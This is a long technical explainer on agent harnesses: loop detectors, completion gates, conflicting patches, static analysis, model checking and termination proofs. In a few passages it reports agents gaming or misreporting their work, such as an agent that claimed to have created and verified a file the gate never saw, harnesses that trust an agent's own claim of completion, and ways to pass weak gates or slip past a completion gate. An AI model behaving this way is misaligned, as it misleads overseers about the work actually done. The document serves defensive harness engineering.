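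This is weak evidence against the bonus. A memory conflict on the researchers' computers stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 training steps, and the version without the bonus had also solved only 78 questions at step 850. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative and plan to repeat the run. They do give a reason to expect little benefit from the bonus. The untrained model already produced about 40 different search sequences per question, so it probably didn't lack variety.

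The most encouraging result comes from penalizing repeated observations. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld's household tasks and subtracted 1/40 of the success reward whenever an observation repeated an earlier one in the same episode. After 100 training steps, the model succeeded in 58% of episodes, compared with 39% for a model trained without the penalty. The share of repeated observations fell from 59% to 37%. They trained each version only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

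In the log example, a penalty has an advantage over a bonus because the agent would be neither penalized nor rewarded for readings that look new, so it would still get the most reward by finishing the task. The size of the penalty has to be chosen carefully, since a penalty of 1/10 of the success reward made training unstable and one of 1/100 made no difference.

The penalty could also teach an agent not to wait. In the build that needs six checks, four of the "running" replies repeat an earlier one, and the penalties for them would add up to a tenth of the reward for success. If a build returned "running" 50 times, the penalties would exceed that reward, and an agent trained on such builds would learn to give up at once. The experiment couldn't reveal this because ALFWorld has nothing like a slow build. ALFWorld also has a fixed set of replies, so exact comparison works well there. Dupty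 and colleagues note that less regular text would need a looser comparison.

The penalty also changed how agents failed. After full training, repeated observations made up 27% of the steps in the penalised agent's failed episodes, compared with 72% for a model trained with a competing method. The penalised agent kept finding new situations until it ran out of steps. Only about six of its 128 episodes failed, so the exact figure means little, but the pattern matters for a harness. An agent that wanders through new places without finishing is as stuck as one that repeats itself, and a check for repetition won't detect it.

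### Novelty rules in a harness

Most of this evidence comes from training and only partly applies to harnesses. In training, the developer can spot a badly chosen bonus from poor scores over thousands of attempts and discard the model before anyone uses it. A harness rule directly affects a user's run, and the model never learned to work under it. But a model in a harness also doesn't learn to exploit the bonus. It will read the log 200 times only if the harness uses the bonus to choose actions, or if the model repeats the reading for some other reason.

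Few failures of novelty bonuses in a harness have been documented. The log, the game screen and the nine files are constructed examples that follow from the arithmetic, not reported incidents. Harm from bans on repetition is better documented. A loop detector that blocks a repeated call is a mild form of such a ban, and the false stops in Gemini CLI and Cursor are real cases.

A harness can also help an agent explore by recording what the agent has tried, without rewarding or forbidding anything. Park and colleagues gave agents a structured list of visited places, unvisited places and the tasks found so far.

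| Model | Success without the list | Success with the list | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% | 94 without, 68 with |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% | 93 without, 66 with |

JafariRaviz and colleagues found a similar effect on the hidden curve. Every few queries, they replaced the history of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with a summary that listed the points it had tried and the gaps between them. With six summaries, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62, still well below the simple program's 0.97.

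A list of what the agent has already tried leaves the model free to go back when the task requires it, so it can't trap the agent the way a ban can. It works best where the harness can tell what remains unexplored, as on a grid or a number line. In a codebase, the harness can list the files the agent has read, but not the approaches it hasn't thought of. Entries can also become outdated, so each one should include the time of the attempt and the error that caused it to fail.

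## Patches that conflict with each other or outlast the model they were written for

A harness usually runs several patches at once. Each may leave the agent a way out on its own, but together they can trap the agent if one patch blocks the way out that another depends on.

### A test that the agent must rerun and may not

Suppose an agent has correctly repaired a date function. The test needs a database that takes four minutes to start, and until then every run prints the same "connection refused" error. The harness has two patches:

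- **Completion gate:** The agent may finish only if the session log shows that `run_tests()` has passed since the last edit.
- **Loop detector:** If a call has returned the same result twice, the harness blocks it until the user sends a new message.

| State | Agent runs the test | Agent tries to finish | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no runs yet, database starting | Fails, leads to B | Refused | Database starts, next run passes |
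| B: one failed run, database starting | Fails, leads to C | Refused | Database starts, next run passes |
| C: two failed runs, database starting | Blocked | Refused | Leads to D |
| D: two failed runs, database ready | Blocked | Refused | Stays in D |

The agent can still finish from A or B if it waits for the database before testing again. It can't finish from C, because waiting leads to D, where it only needs a test run but the detector forbids one. Editing files doesn't help, and neither does cheating by weakening the test, because the weakened test would also have to run. An agent that keeps trying is in a livelock, alternating between blocked tests and refused exits.

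The agent gets stuck only when both patches are installed. Without the detector, it can rerun the test until the database is ready. Without the gate, it can stop at C and report that the database is still starting. A developer who tested each patch separately on this task would approve both, which is consistent with Ramadge and Wonham's result about pairs of nonblocking supervisors.

AtomCode has a similar detector. According to the source code of *atomcode-core 4.23.1*, it blocks the third identical call if the first two had the same output, and the sixth regardless of output. The higher limit is meant to let the agent keep checking on a service that is starting up, according to a comment in the code. But the agent gets the extra checks only if the replies differ, as they do in the project's own test, where each reply is numbered. If a service replies "starting" every time, the detector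 blocks the third check.

Unlike the example, AtomCode gives the agent a way out, because a successful new file edit clears the detector's record. An agent blocked by the gate could add a pointless comment to a file and get two more test runs. AtomCode's refusal message lists changing the command, reading other files, editing code, or stopping to ask the user as options. Here the code is already correct, and the gate accepts neither a different command nor a stop.

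The trap also depends on whether the model or the gate runs the test. The gate may run it, as the stop hook does in the online guide Agentic Software Engineering. If the detector also monitors only the model's calls, each attempt to finish repeats the test without triggering the detector, and the agent can leave D.

### Deciding which patch gives way

A priority rule can remove the trap without removing either patch.

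| Rule | Database starts after four minutes | Database never starts |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | Can get stuck | Can get stuck |
| The gate wins, so the detector ignores the required test | Finishes with a passing test | Can rerun the test forever |
| The detector wins, so a blocked test lets the agent stop | May stop with a correct but untested repair | Stops with a report |
| The gate wins for ten more runs, then the detector wins | Finishes with a passing test | Stops with a report after twelve runs |

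The last rule works if the harness spaces the ten extra runs 30 seconds apart, which covers five minutes. It wastes up to ten runs when the database is broken, and if the database needs six minutes, the repair would still go untested. An agent could also use the rule to get past the gate by running a failing test until the detector blocks it, so the harness has to record such a stop as "tests not passed".

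The rule also makes the patches depend on each other. The gate has to pass the detector the exact call to exempt. A developer who changes one patch has to check the other.

Some harnesses use a list of exceptions instead. The agent zeptoclaw relaxes its loop limits for commands that contain text such as "status", "poll", "wait" or `kubectl get`. This helps with many status checks, but not with `run_tests()`, which contains none of these strings. A search of the code for `await` could get the relaxed limits by accident because it contains "wait".

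### Feature interaction in telephone systems

Telephone engineers have studied such conflicts for decades. Computer-controlled switches, introduced in the 1960s, let companies add optional features such as call forwarding to the basic service. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave (1999) defines a feature interaction as any way that features modify or influence another feature in determining what the whole system does.

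One of Zave's cases is a livelock. A feature called Call ASAP waits until two phones are free, calls the subscriber, then calls the other person and connects them. If any step fails, it tries again a short time later. Alice and Bob both activate it to reach each other while Alice is on the phone. Once both phones are free, the two copies start calling at about the same moment, and each fails because the other is using the phones. They retry at about the same moment and fail again, although the phones are idle between attempts.

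Call ASAP works when only one person uses it, so testing a single copy wouldn't reveal the fault. Giving one feature priority over another wouldn't fix it, since both copies are the same feature, but a random delay before each retry probably would. Two sub-agents could get stuck in the same way if they need the same two locked files and retry on the same schedule.

Priorities do help when different features respond to the same event. If a line is busy, the system might forward the call, offer voicemail or try again later. Zave describes a design in which each response has a condition and a priority, and only the highest-priority response whose condition holds takes effect. Without priorities, adding a response with condition E₂ means changing the older response's condition from E₁ to "E₁ and not E₂". In a harness, this would mean writing an exception into the loop detector for every new patch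 that needs one. Telephone manufacturers document these rules for operators. For example, Cisco's *Network and Subscriber Feature Descriptions* (2011), a manual for a telephone switch, has sections on which features take precedence and which inhibit others.

Similar conflicts occur in other software. *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?* (2020) examines an email program with seven optional features. Encryption and forwarding, for example, each work alone but misbehave together. Ten of the 21 possible pairs interact in unwanted ways, and five of those ten involve encryption. The researchers chose this program because it has many interactions, so the share in a typical harness may be much lower.

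### Ten patches have 1,024 settings

Ten patches that can each be on or off form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Testing each patch alone covers ten of those combinations, none with two patches on, so it can't reveal a conflict like the one between the gate and the detector.

Testing all 1,024 settings may be unnecessary. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that no failure in the real software systems studied required a combination of more than six input values or settings. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

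One test that turns each of ten patches on or off covers one on-off combination for each of the 120 groups of three patches. An article in LogiGear Magazine gives a set of 13 tests that covers all eight combinations for every group of three.

Agents need far more runs than this, because the same setting can succeed once and fail the next time, and because the trap in the example appears only in tasks with a slow database. With 50 tasks and five runs of each, testing the 13 settings takes 3,250 runs, compared with 256,000 for all 1,024. A company can afford 3,250 runs, but a volunteer project perhaps cannot.

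### Conflicts in working harnesses

Two rules conflicted in this way in hermes-agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research. After compaction, the agent kept rereading the same files without writing anything. In pull request 705 of the NousResearch/hermes-agent repository, 0xbyt4 (2026) traced the loop to two harness rules. The compaction summary didn't record which files the agent had read, and another rule put the to-do list, including completed items, back into the context.

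The fix removed completed items from the list and blocked the third read of the same part of a file. It also added a message after compaction that listed the files already read and told the model not to read them again. The project accepted the fix on 10 March 2026, and its maintainer, teknium1, loosened the block the same day. The original block could have stopped an agent from rereading a file to check an edit. The new version counts only consecutive reads and blocks the fourth.

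In issue 2224 of the same repository, teknium1 reported that the harness inserted the message as if the user had written it, which could confuse the model about what it had been asked to do. The message appeared in seven logged sessions. teknium1 recommended removing it because the block on repeated reads already made it unnecessary.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a conflict between prompt instructions. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Engineers found this by removing prompt lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction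 four days after adding it.

### Patches written for an older model

*Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) describes unforeseen interactions between new and old features as a known cause of software ageing, in which a program fails more often over time. A patch can also become outdated while the rest of the harness stays the same, as Anthropic's context resets did when a new model made them unnecessary.

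Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code shows how quickly a fix can outlast the model it was written for. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the prompts before and after the September 2025 release for Sonnet 4.5 and found that the prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169. Some corrective instructions appeared to be unnecessary because the new model already behaved that way. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company later removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

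One of the deleted rules was to write no comments in code by default. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong. Newer models can judge when a comment is useful, and the replacement rule is to write code that matches its surroundings. Anthropic also found single requests that contained contradictory instructions about comments and documentation. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort. The programmer Simon Willison, reporting on an interview with Claude Code staff in July 2026, noted that long lists of prohibitions can reduce the quality of results from the latest models.

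Anthropic's engineers have also removed harness components that control the order of work. In one harness for building whole applications, the agent worked in "sprints" of one feature each, and a second agent tested every sprint. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that when its engineers first tried to simplify this harness, they removed so much at once that performance fell and they couldn't tell which components had mattered. They then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, they could drop the sprints, and the model spent over two hours building a music program without them.

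The testing agent remained, but it ran only after the building agent had finished. It found that audio clips in the music program couldn't be moved and that the record button didn't record. The new model handled easier tasks reliably on its own, so for those tasks the testing agent had become an unnecessary expense.

### Removing loop guards

Some developers have applied the same reasoning to rules meant to keep agents from getting stuck. OpenClaw advises that the strongest models rarely need its rolling loop detectors. It made an exception for its former post-compaction guard, because loops at that point could otherwise use tokens without limit.

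OpenClaw told users of strong models that they could leave the main switch at `false` and still have the guard. But the guard ran only if the switch was unset or set to `true`. Explicitly setting it to `false` turned off both protections, and the sample configuration included that line.

koda-core removed a step limit. A comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs* explains that the developers deleted the cap for sub-agents under the principle "Build for the world six months from now", and that Codex and Zed have no such cap either. The main agent still stops after 200 steps unless the user extends the run, and the check for five identical calls in a row remains. The comment doesn't report how often sub-agents had reached the old cap or what happened when they did.

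A sub-agent that cycles through three failing commands never makes five identical calls in a row, so in koda-core only a cancellation, a stop from the model's provider or the limits on its context would end that loop. The change is also risky because developers often run sub-agents on weaker models. Anthropic recommends using a sub-agent when part of a job needs a cheaper model.

### When removing a guard makes sense

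A guard can be worth keeping even if it almost never goes off. Let p be the probability that it prevents a costly loop in a given run, L the cost of that loop, q the probability of a false stop and F the cost of a false stop. Ignoring the cost of maintaining the guard, it pays for itself if

pL > qF.

Suppose the guard prevents a $400 loop once in 10,000 runs and causes a false stop costing $5 once in 1,000 runs. On average, it saves 4 cents per run and costs half a cent, so the developer should keep it. If a new model loops a tenth as often, the saving falls to 0.4 cents and the guard costs more than it saves.

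False stops can also become more common as models improve. koda-core doesn't limit tool calls per turn because the strongest models send 30 or more at once. A limit of 20 might have been harmless for an older model, but it would now interrupt ordinary work.

It is hard to show that loops have become rare enough. If a developer sees no loops in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a loop. Anthropic's finding of no measurable loss after its prompt cut is good evidence about ordinary coding quality but weak evidence about failures this rare. The brevity instruction had also passed weeks of testing before its problems were found.

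An agent's behaviour can change even when its user keeps the same model. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness clear it on every later turn, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug during testing, and fixed it on 10 April. A user who had switched off a loop detector in February because recent runs were clean might have needed it in April.

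The bug didn't affect developers who called the model directly from their own harnesses, but they face a similar risk when they switch models or a provider updates one. Anthropic now applies each model-specific prompt change only to the model it was written for. Rules deleted for one model can also stay in place for weaker ones. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured the prompts that Claude Code sends and found that Opus 4.8 received 830 words, down from 2,686, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full set of rules.

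A developer can record which model each loop guard was written for and what failure prompted it, so that the harness can turn the relevant guards back on when it starts a sub-agent on a cheaper model. A limit on total spending should stay on for every model, since it protects the owner's money whatever causes the loop.

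## Checking a harness by static analysis, model checking and proof

Test runs are a slow way to rule out rare loops. A developer can instead examine the rules that allow loops in the harness's code, without running the agent. Static analysis searches the code for loops that lack a limit. Model checking explores every state of a simplified description of the harness. A mathematical proof covers every run that meets its assumptions. The guarantees get stronger in that order, but each holds only for what the developer has described correctly.

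### Searching the code for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analyser that looks for "infinite agentic loops" in Python projects that use any of eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The framework creates many of the relevant loops, so a search for the word `while` would miss them. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and a rule for choosing the next step in another, and the framework connects the two when the program runs.

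IAL-Scan works in four steps:

1. It lists the parts of the program that matter for looping, including model calls, tool calls, updates to the message history, exits and limits. It adds the connections that the framework would make at run time.
2. It joins these parts into a graph and looks for groups in which every part can lead back to every other. Each group contains a path that can repeat.
3. It drops groups that do nothing costly or that fit a harmless pattern, such as reading search results page by page. For the rest, it checks whether a limit covers the repeating path.
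4. A language model reviews the remaining candidates. It can remove false alarms but can't add findings.

In the third step, a limit counts only if it bounds the loop being checked. Suppose an agent has ten turns to write a report, and an evaluator sends rejected reports back for another try. The ten-turn limit ends each try, but nothing limits the number of tries, so IAL-Scan doesn't count the inner limit as a bound on the outer loop of retries.

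### A web search that can go on forever

The main example comes from the dataelement/bisheng repository, in a function that sends requests to models from the AI company Moonshot. In simplified form, the function does this:

```
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
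            add reply and a tool message to messages
        else:
            break
return reply
```

If the model requests a web search, the code adds two messages to the conversation and sends it back to the model. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

IAL-Scan represents this as a loop that contains a costly model call and a growing list of messages. It also records the exit, but doesn't count it as a limit because the exit depends on what the model writes. The function has no maximum number of searches and no timeout of its own, so IAL-Scan reports it.

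The `break` creates another way to get stuck because it exits only the inner loop. If the model calls some other tool first, the code adds nothing to the conversation and sends the same request again. Gumaan's experiments suggest this is a poor way to retry.

Another finding is a patch with no retry limit. When the model returns an empty reply, the code in NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. This helps with an occasional empty reply, but if the model keeps returning nothing, the code keeps adding the same message and each request is longer than the last.

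### What IAL-Scan found and what it can miss

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories. The static steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common kinds were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In all six false alarms, the code had a limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a counter outside the loop.

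The confirmations show that nothing in the code reliably ends these loops, but not how often any of them fails to end in practice. The precision of 91.9% (68 of 74) also does not measure how many loops IAL-Scan missed. To look for missed loops, the researchers had Codex and a plain language model search the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and found seven more failures. They did not search the other 6,285 projects a second time, so the number of missed loops there is unknown.

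The language model also makes the results less stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the static steps produced the same 340 candidates every time, but the final reports contained 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, only 41 remained. A developer checking a single harness can skip the model's review and read the candidates directly, since the affected projects had an average of 1.3 each.

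IAL-Scan doesn't cover some traps. It excludes loops whose only fault is that the agent's work gets it no closer to its goal. If an agent has a limit of 200 steps and spends them all on variations of a hopeless idea, IAL-Scan reports nothing because the loop has a limit. It also doesn't check whether a limit is so low that it stops useful work. Because it searches only for loops, it won't find a harness that waits forever for an answer. It also analyzes only Python, so it can't examine the loop detectors in Crush and koda-core, which are written in Go and Rust.

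### Model checking a detector that asks permission

A model checker takes a description of a system's states and steps, together with a requirement. If a run violates the requirement, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. Spin and NuSMV are widely used model checkers.

The following description, in simplified notation, covers a loop detector that asks the user for permission after three repeats:

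```
State
  agent:   working, asking, done or stopped
  repeats: 0 to 3
  user:    present or absent (does not change during a run)

Start
  agent = working, repeats = 0, user = present or absent

Steps
  Repeat:  if agent = working and repeats < 3,  add 1 to repeats
  Finish:  if agent = working and repeats < 3,  agent becomes done
  Alarm:   if agent = working and repeats = 3,  agent becomes asking
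  Allow:   if agent = asking and user = present,
           agent becomes working and repeats becomes 0
  Refuse:  if agent = asking and user = present, agent becomes stopped

Requirement
  In every run, agent eventually becomes done or stopped.
```

The system can reach only 17 states, so a checker finishes almost at once. It finds this violation:

| State | Agent | Repeats | User | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
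| 1 | working | 0 | absent | Repeat |
| 2 | working | 1 | absent | Repeat |
| 3 | working | 2 | absent | Repeat |
| 4 | working | 3 | absent | Alarm |
| 5 | asking | 3 | absent | None possible |

State 5 is a deadlock because both Allow and Refuse require a user. OpenCode's sub-agents hung for this reason. The developer can find the hang this way without foreseeing it, but must include the possibility that the user is absent.

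The obvious repair is a timeout:

```
  Timeout: if agent = asking, agent becomes stopped
```

The deadlock is gone, but the checker returns another counterexample, this time with the user present. The agent repeats itself three times, the detector prompts the user, who lets the agent continue, and the count resets to zero, so the cycle can go on forever. This may be acceptable if a person considers each request, but with automatic approval it is the same livelock as in altimate-code.

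A third version also counts approvals. No step resets this count, and Allow is possible only while it is below two. Every run ends within 15 steps if the harness always takes a step when one is possible. The longest run has three rounds, each with three repeats and an alarm, with one approval after each of the first two rounds and a refusal or timeout at the end.

The checker can't detect whether this last version stops useful work, because the description doesn't include the purpose of the repeated calls. To find out, the developer would have to add a task such as the build that needs six checks, and require that the agent can still finish it.

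A description can also misstate how the harness behaves. A developer describing OpenCode's intended design would probably have written that a cancellation ends the sub-agent's wait, but in practice it didn't. The checker could then have reported no deadlock in the design.

### How far model checking reaches

The main technical limit is the number of states. If ten patches each have 17 states of their own, the combined system has up to 17¹⁰, or about two trillion. Many combinations may be unreachable, but the checker still has to work out which ones. Checking each patch separately would keep the number of states small but miss conflicts between patches.

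Dantas and colleagues report in their review that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies showed model checking on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. Most of this work checks an agent's plan against safety rules. Checking a loop detector is easier because its rules are fixed before the run, while the language model may write a new plan after every result. The description given to the checker can also leave out almost everything the language model writes.

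A developer could ask a language model to write the description, but a description can be grammatically valid and still wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. The grammar was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was correct in only 24.8%. A model trained further for the task reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, but these errors are hard to notice because the checker can report "no violation found" whether the description is right or wrong. To help catch them, the developer can remove a safeguard on purpose. If the developer deletes the timeout from the description above and the checker still finds no deadlock, the description is wrong.

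Extracting the description from the code avoids the translation. AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, does this for workflows built with any of four frameworks and takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. In a test on 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy on human approval. Dantas and colleagues assign their lowest certainty rating to the evidence for its speed and defect detection because it comes from one small study. AgentProof also requires all of a workflow's steps to be known in advance, so it can't check agents that decide on each step as they go.

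### A proof for steps that stay finished

A model checker has to cover every state, while a proof can cover harnesses of any size with one argument. Wei gives such a proof for a proposed design called Graph Harness. The harness works from a plan that links each step to the steps that depend on it, with no cycles. Each step has a time limit and a retry limit, and any wait for a person has a time limit too. Once a step has succeeded, failed, been cancelled or been skipped, its status never changes.

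Under these rules, every run ends. Because the arrows form no cycle, there is always an unfinished step that isn't waiting for another unfinished step. The harness can run that step or give up on it, and either way its limits run out eventually. With τᵥ for the time limit on each attempt at step v, bᵥ for its retries and hᵥ for the longest wait for a person, the total time is at most

Σ τᵥ(bᵥ + 1) + Σ hᵥ.

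Suppose the first of three steps has a time limit of 1 minute per attempt and two retries, the second has 2 minutes and one retry, and the third has 5 minutes and no retries. Together they take at most 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 minutes. If one of them also needs an approval that expires after ten minutes, the maximum is 22 minutes.

Wei presents a design without an implementation or experiments. The design doesn't let the harness reopen an earlier step, which agents often need to do. If the agent writes a program in step 1 and the tests fail in step 2, the harness can't return to step 1. It has to retry the tests, then change the settings of the failed step, before it can request a new plan. The new plan comes with new time and retry limits, so bounding the whole task also requires a limit on the number of plans.

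### Letting a later failure reopen earlier work

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a limit for harnesses in which a later failure can reopen an earlier step. Each step has an agent that does the work, a gate that checks it and a maximum number of attempts. If a step uses all its attempts without passing, the harness can carry out a repair, which reopens an earlier step and everything that depends on it, and gives them all fresh attempts. Without these, a reopened step that had already used all its attempts could do nothing.

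Those fresh attempts also make an endless run possible. Suppose an agent writes a program, and the next two steps test its speed and its memory use. The speed test fails, so the harness reopens the writing step. The agent makes the program faster by storing more data, but then the memory test fails. The harness reopens the writing step again, the agent stores less data, and the speed test fails again.

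A developer might limit each test to two repairs, since every other limit in the harness applies to a single step. But if reopening a step resets all its counters, two tests can undo each other's repairs forever, because each is allowed two more repairs after every round and no counter reaches its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with two steps that repair each other directly, although in their own design a step can reopen only earlier steps.

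Their solution is one repair limit, R, for the whole run, which nothing resets. Separate limits would also work if nothing reset them, since two tests with two repairs each would run out after four. A single count is easier to protect, and it makes the worst case easy to calculate. If step v may use mᵥ attempts each time it is opened, the run makes at most

(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

attempts. With limits of 3, 4 and 5 attempts and R = 2, that is 3 × 12 = 36.

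The proof follows two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left:

| Point in the run | Repairs left | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 12 |
| Steps 1 and 2 pass at once, step 3 fails five times | 2 | 5 |
| A repair reopens step 1 | 1 | 12 |

The number of attempts left can go back up, but only when the number of repairs left goes down. The pair always reaches zero, like a countdown in hours and minutes, where the minutes jump from 0 to 59 each time the hours drop by one.

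The limit of 36 is often higher than necessary. If the three steps follow one another and every repair reopens step 2, the later rounds involve only steps 2 and 3, so the run makes at most 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because a user can calculate the limit from the settings alone, before approving a run.

An attempt may be a whole agent run with hundreds of model calls. The theorem assumes that each attempt ends, so attempts need limits of their own. It also excludes runs that are waiting for a person, so it wouldn't have ruled out OpenCode's deadlock, whereas Wei's rules would have required a timeout there.

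The count of repairs also has to survive a restart. The harness in *Bounded Loops* reads it from a permanent log. When the researchers kept the count in memory instead, restarting the program reset it, and the run kept making repairs without limit.

### A limit in the settings but not in the code

A proof describes what a harness does if the code follows the rules. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their attempt limits with a simple scripted worker in place of a language model, and the number of attempts matched the prediction in all 13 cases. But they also found that the code didn't enforce some of the limits in their harness.

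All 69 tasks in the catalogue had a time limit. The harness checked the limit only between attempts, so an attempt that had started could run past it. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

The limits had no effect because they weren't enforced, but enforcing them without raising them would have stopped most useful work. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The tests had passed because the scripted workers needed only about 0.4 seconds per attempt. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds, which left time for about one attempt. The researchers raised the limits to 90 seconds per permitted attempt, plus some time for a final report.

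A rule meant to stop a run after several attempts that changed no files had also failed. Six versions of the code compared the files with a copy from the start of the run instead of one from the previous attempt. After one early change, every later attempt counted as progress, even if the agent did nothing.

The researchers recommend asking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If no test would fail, the limit may exist only in the settings. This check takes little effort and applies to any harness, including one whose developer doesn't plan to prove anything about it.

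### Testing the gates

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that their harness never marks a step as done unless its gate has passed it. The agent can't change the gate's files, and the gate doesn't read the agent's account of its work, so the result is only as reliable as the gate. Wei gives a formula for how gate errors compound over a whole plan. If an output that passes has a 95% chance of being correct at each of ten steps, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Wei assumes the 95%, which would have to be measured for a real gate.

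To measure it, the researchers took outputs that had passed a gate and altered them. Some alterations made the output useless, for example by emptying the file, so the gate should have rejected it. Others changed nothing important, so the gate should still have accepted it. The kind of alteration determined the right answer before the gate checked the altered output.

Gates that had already passed review turned out to contain 47 defects. A common fault was a check that passes when the thing it checks is missing. One gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. Deleting all the transactions satisfied both conditions, since both totals were then zero and no transaction lacked a category. Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for citations to law reports on a list, so it missed invented citations to any other report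 and passed the document.

The researchers describe all 47 defects as examples of this fault, but their own count includes three kinds. In 34 cases a gate accepted bad work, in two it rejected good work, and in 11 it reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected. The last kind ends a run that could have continued, because the harness treats "couldn't judge" as a fault in the gate and stops. An agent that writes a broken file, for example, should get another attempt.

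The usual fix is to make the gate confirm that the thing it checks exists before checking it. The accounts gate, for example, now requires all the original transactions to be present. But a gate that requires too many items will reject legitimate work.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 outputs that the alterations had ruined. But the researchers had used the same alterations to find the defects, so this mainly shows that they had fixed the defects those alterations could reveal. They then left the gates unchanged and tried new alterations that kept an output's structure but removed its content, such as deleting all the text under a document's headings.

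| Alterations | Ruined outputs accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ones used to find and repair defects | 0 of 209 | 0% |
| New ones | 14 of 60 | 23.3% |

Three of the 14 errors came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier found a gate that checked a document's headings but not whether they had any text under them. They fixed that gate and overlooked the same fault in three others.

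The new test first flagged 21 acceptances as wrong, but the gate was right in seven of them. For example, one task required that test code contain no fixed delays, and removing the code had removed the delays too. The researchers dropped these seven cases.

The same people wrote the gates, the alterations and the repairs, so this isn't an independent evaluation. The 23.3% also doesn't estimate how often an agent would get past the gates, because the new alterations targeted a particular weakness and agents make other mistakes. The comparison is more informative than either figure alone. A developer whose gates catch every known kind of bad output should test them on another kind before trusting them.

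Retries make a weak gate more dangerous. If a gate accepts 23.3% of bad outputs and an agent submits three different ones, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.767³ ≈ 0.55,

assuming the errors are independent. Raising an attempt limit to avoid stopping good work therefore also gives bad work more chances to pass.

### Runs that end without useful work

A run can still end badly under any of these guarantees. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention an open-source harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026. It limits the number of rounds but accepts the agent's own statement that the work is finished, so a run can end within the limit with nothing done.

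They saw the opposite failure in their own experiments. They ran four agent programs on four tasks, allowing up to four attempts per task. Three programs finished every task on the first attempt, while the other failed every task after using all four attempts. The researchers had started that program without permission to write files, which made it look like the weakest of the four. With no user present, it automatically refused its own write requests. It also saved files in its own directory, which the gate didn't inspect, and in one check it reported that it had created and verified a file there. After they corrected the setup, all four programs finished every task on the first attempt.

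In another case, the harness withheld a setting that an agent program needed in order to start. The program returned nothing, the harness counted each empty reply as an attempt, and the run stopped at its limit, as the theorem guarantees. The log showed four failed attempts, although the agent had never started.

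## Testing a patch on recorded runs and in controlled trials

A proof can show that a trap exists or that every run ends, but not how often real agents fall into the trap, because that depends on what the model writes and which tasks users bring. It also can't show whether a patch rescues more runs than it ruins. A developer has to count runs to learn either, and the easiest ones to count are already in the logs.

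### Replaying recorded runs

In a replay, the developer feeds a recorded run to the detector step by step and notes where it would have raised an alarm. The model doesn't run again, so a thousand recordings may take only minutes.

Reviewers then label each alarm as correct or false. They also need to read some runs without alarms to find loops the detector missed. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 60 of 1,000 recorded runs, and reviewers find that 25 of those agents were stuck and 35 were making progress. The reviewers then read a random 200 of the other 940 runs and find two loops, which suggests about nine missed loops among the 940. The detector would therefore catch roughly 25 of 34 loops, and more than half of its alarms would be false.

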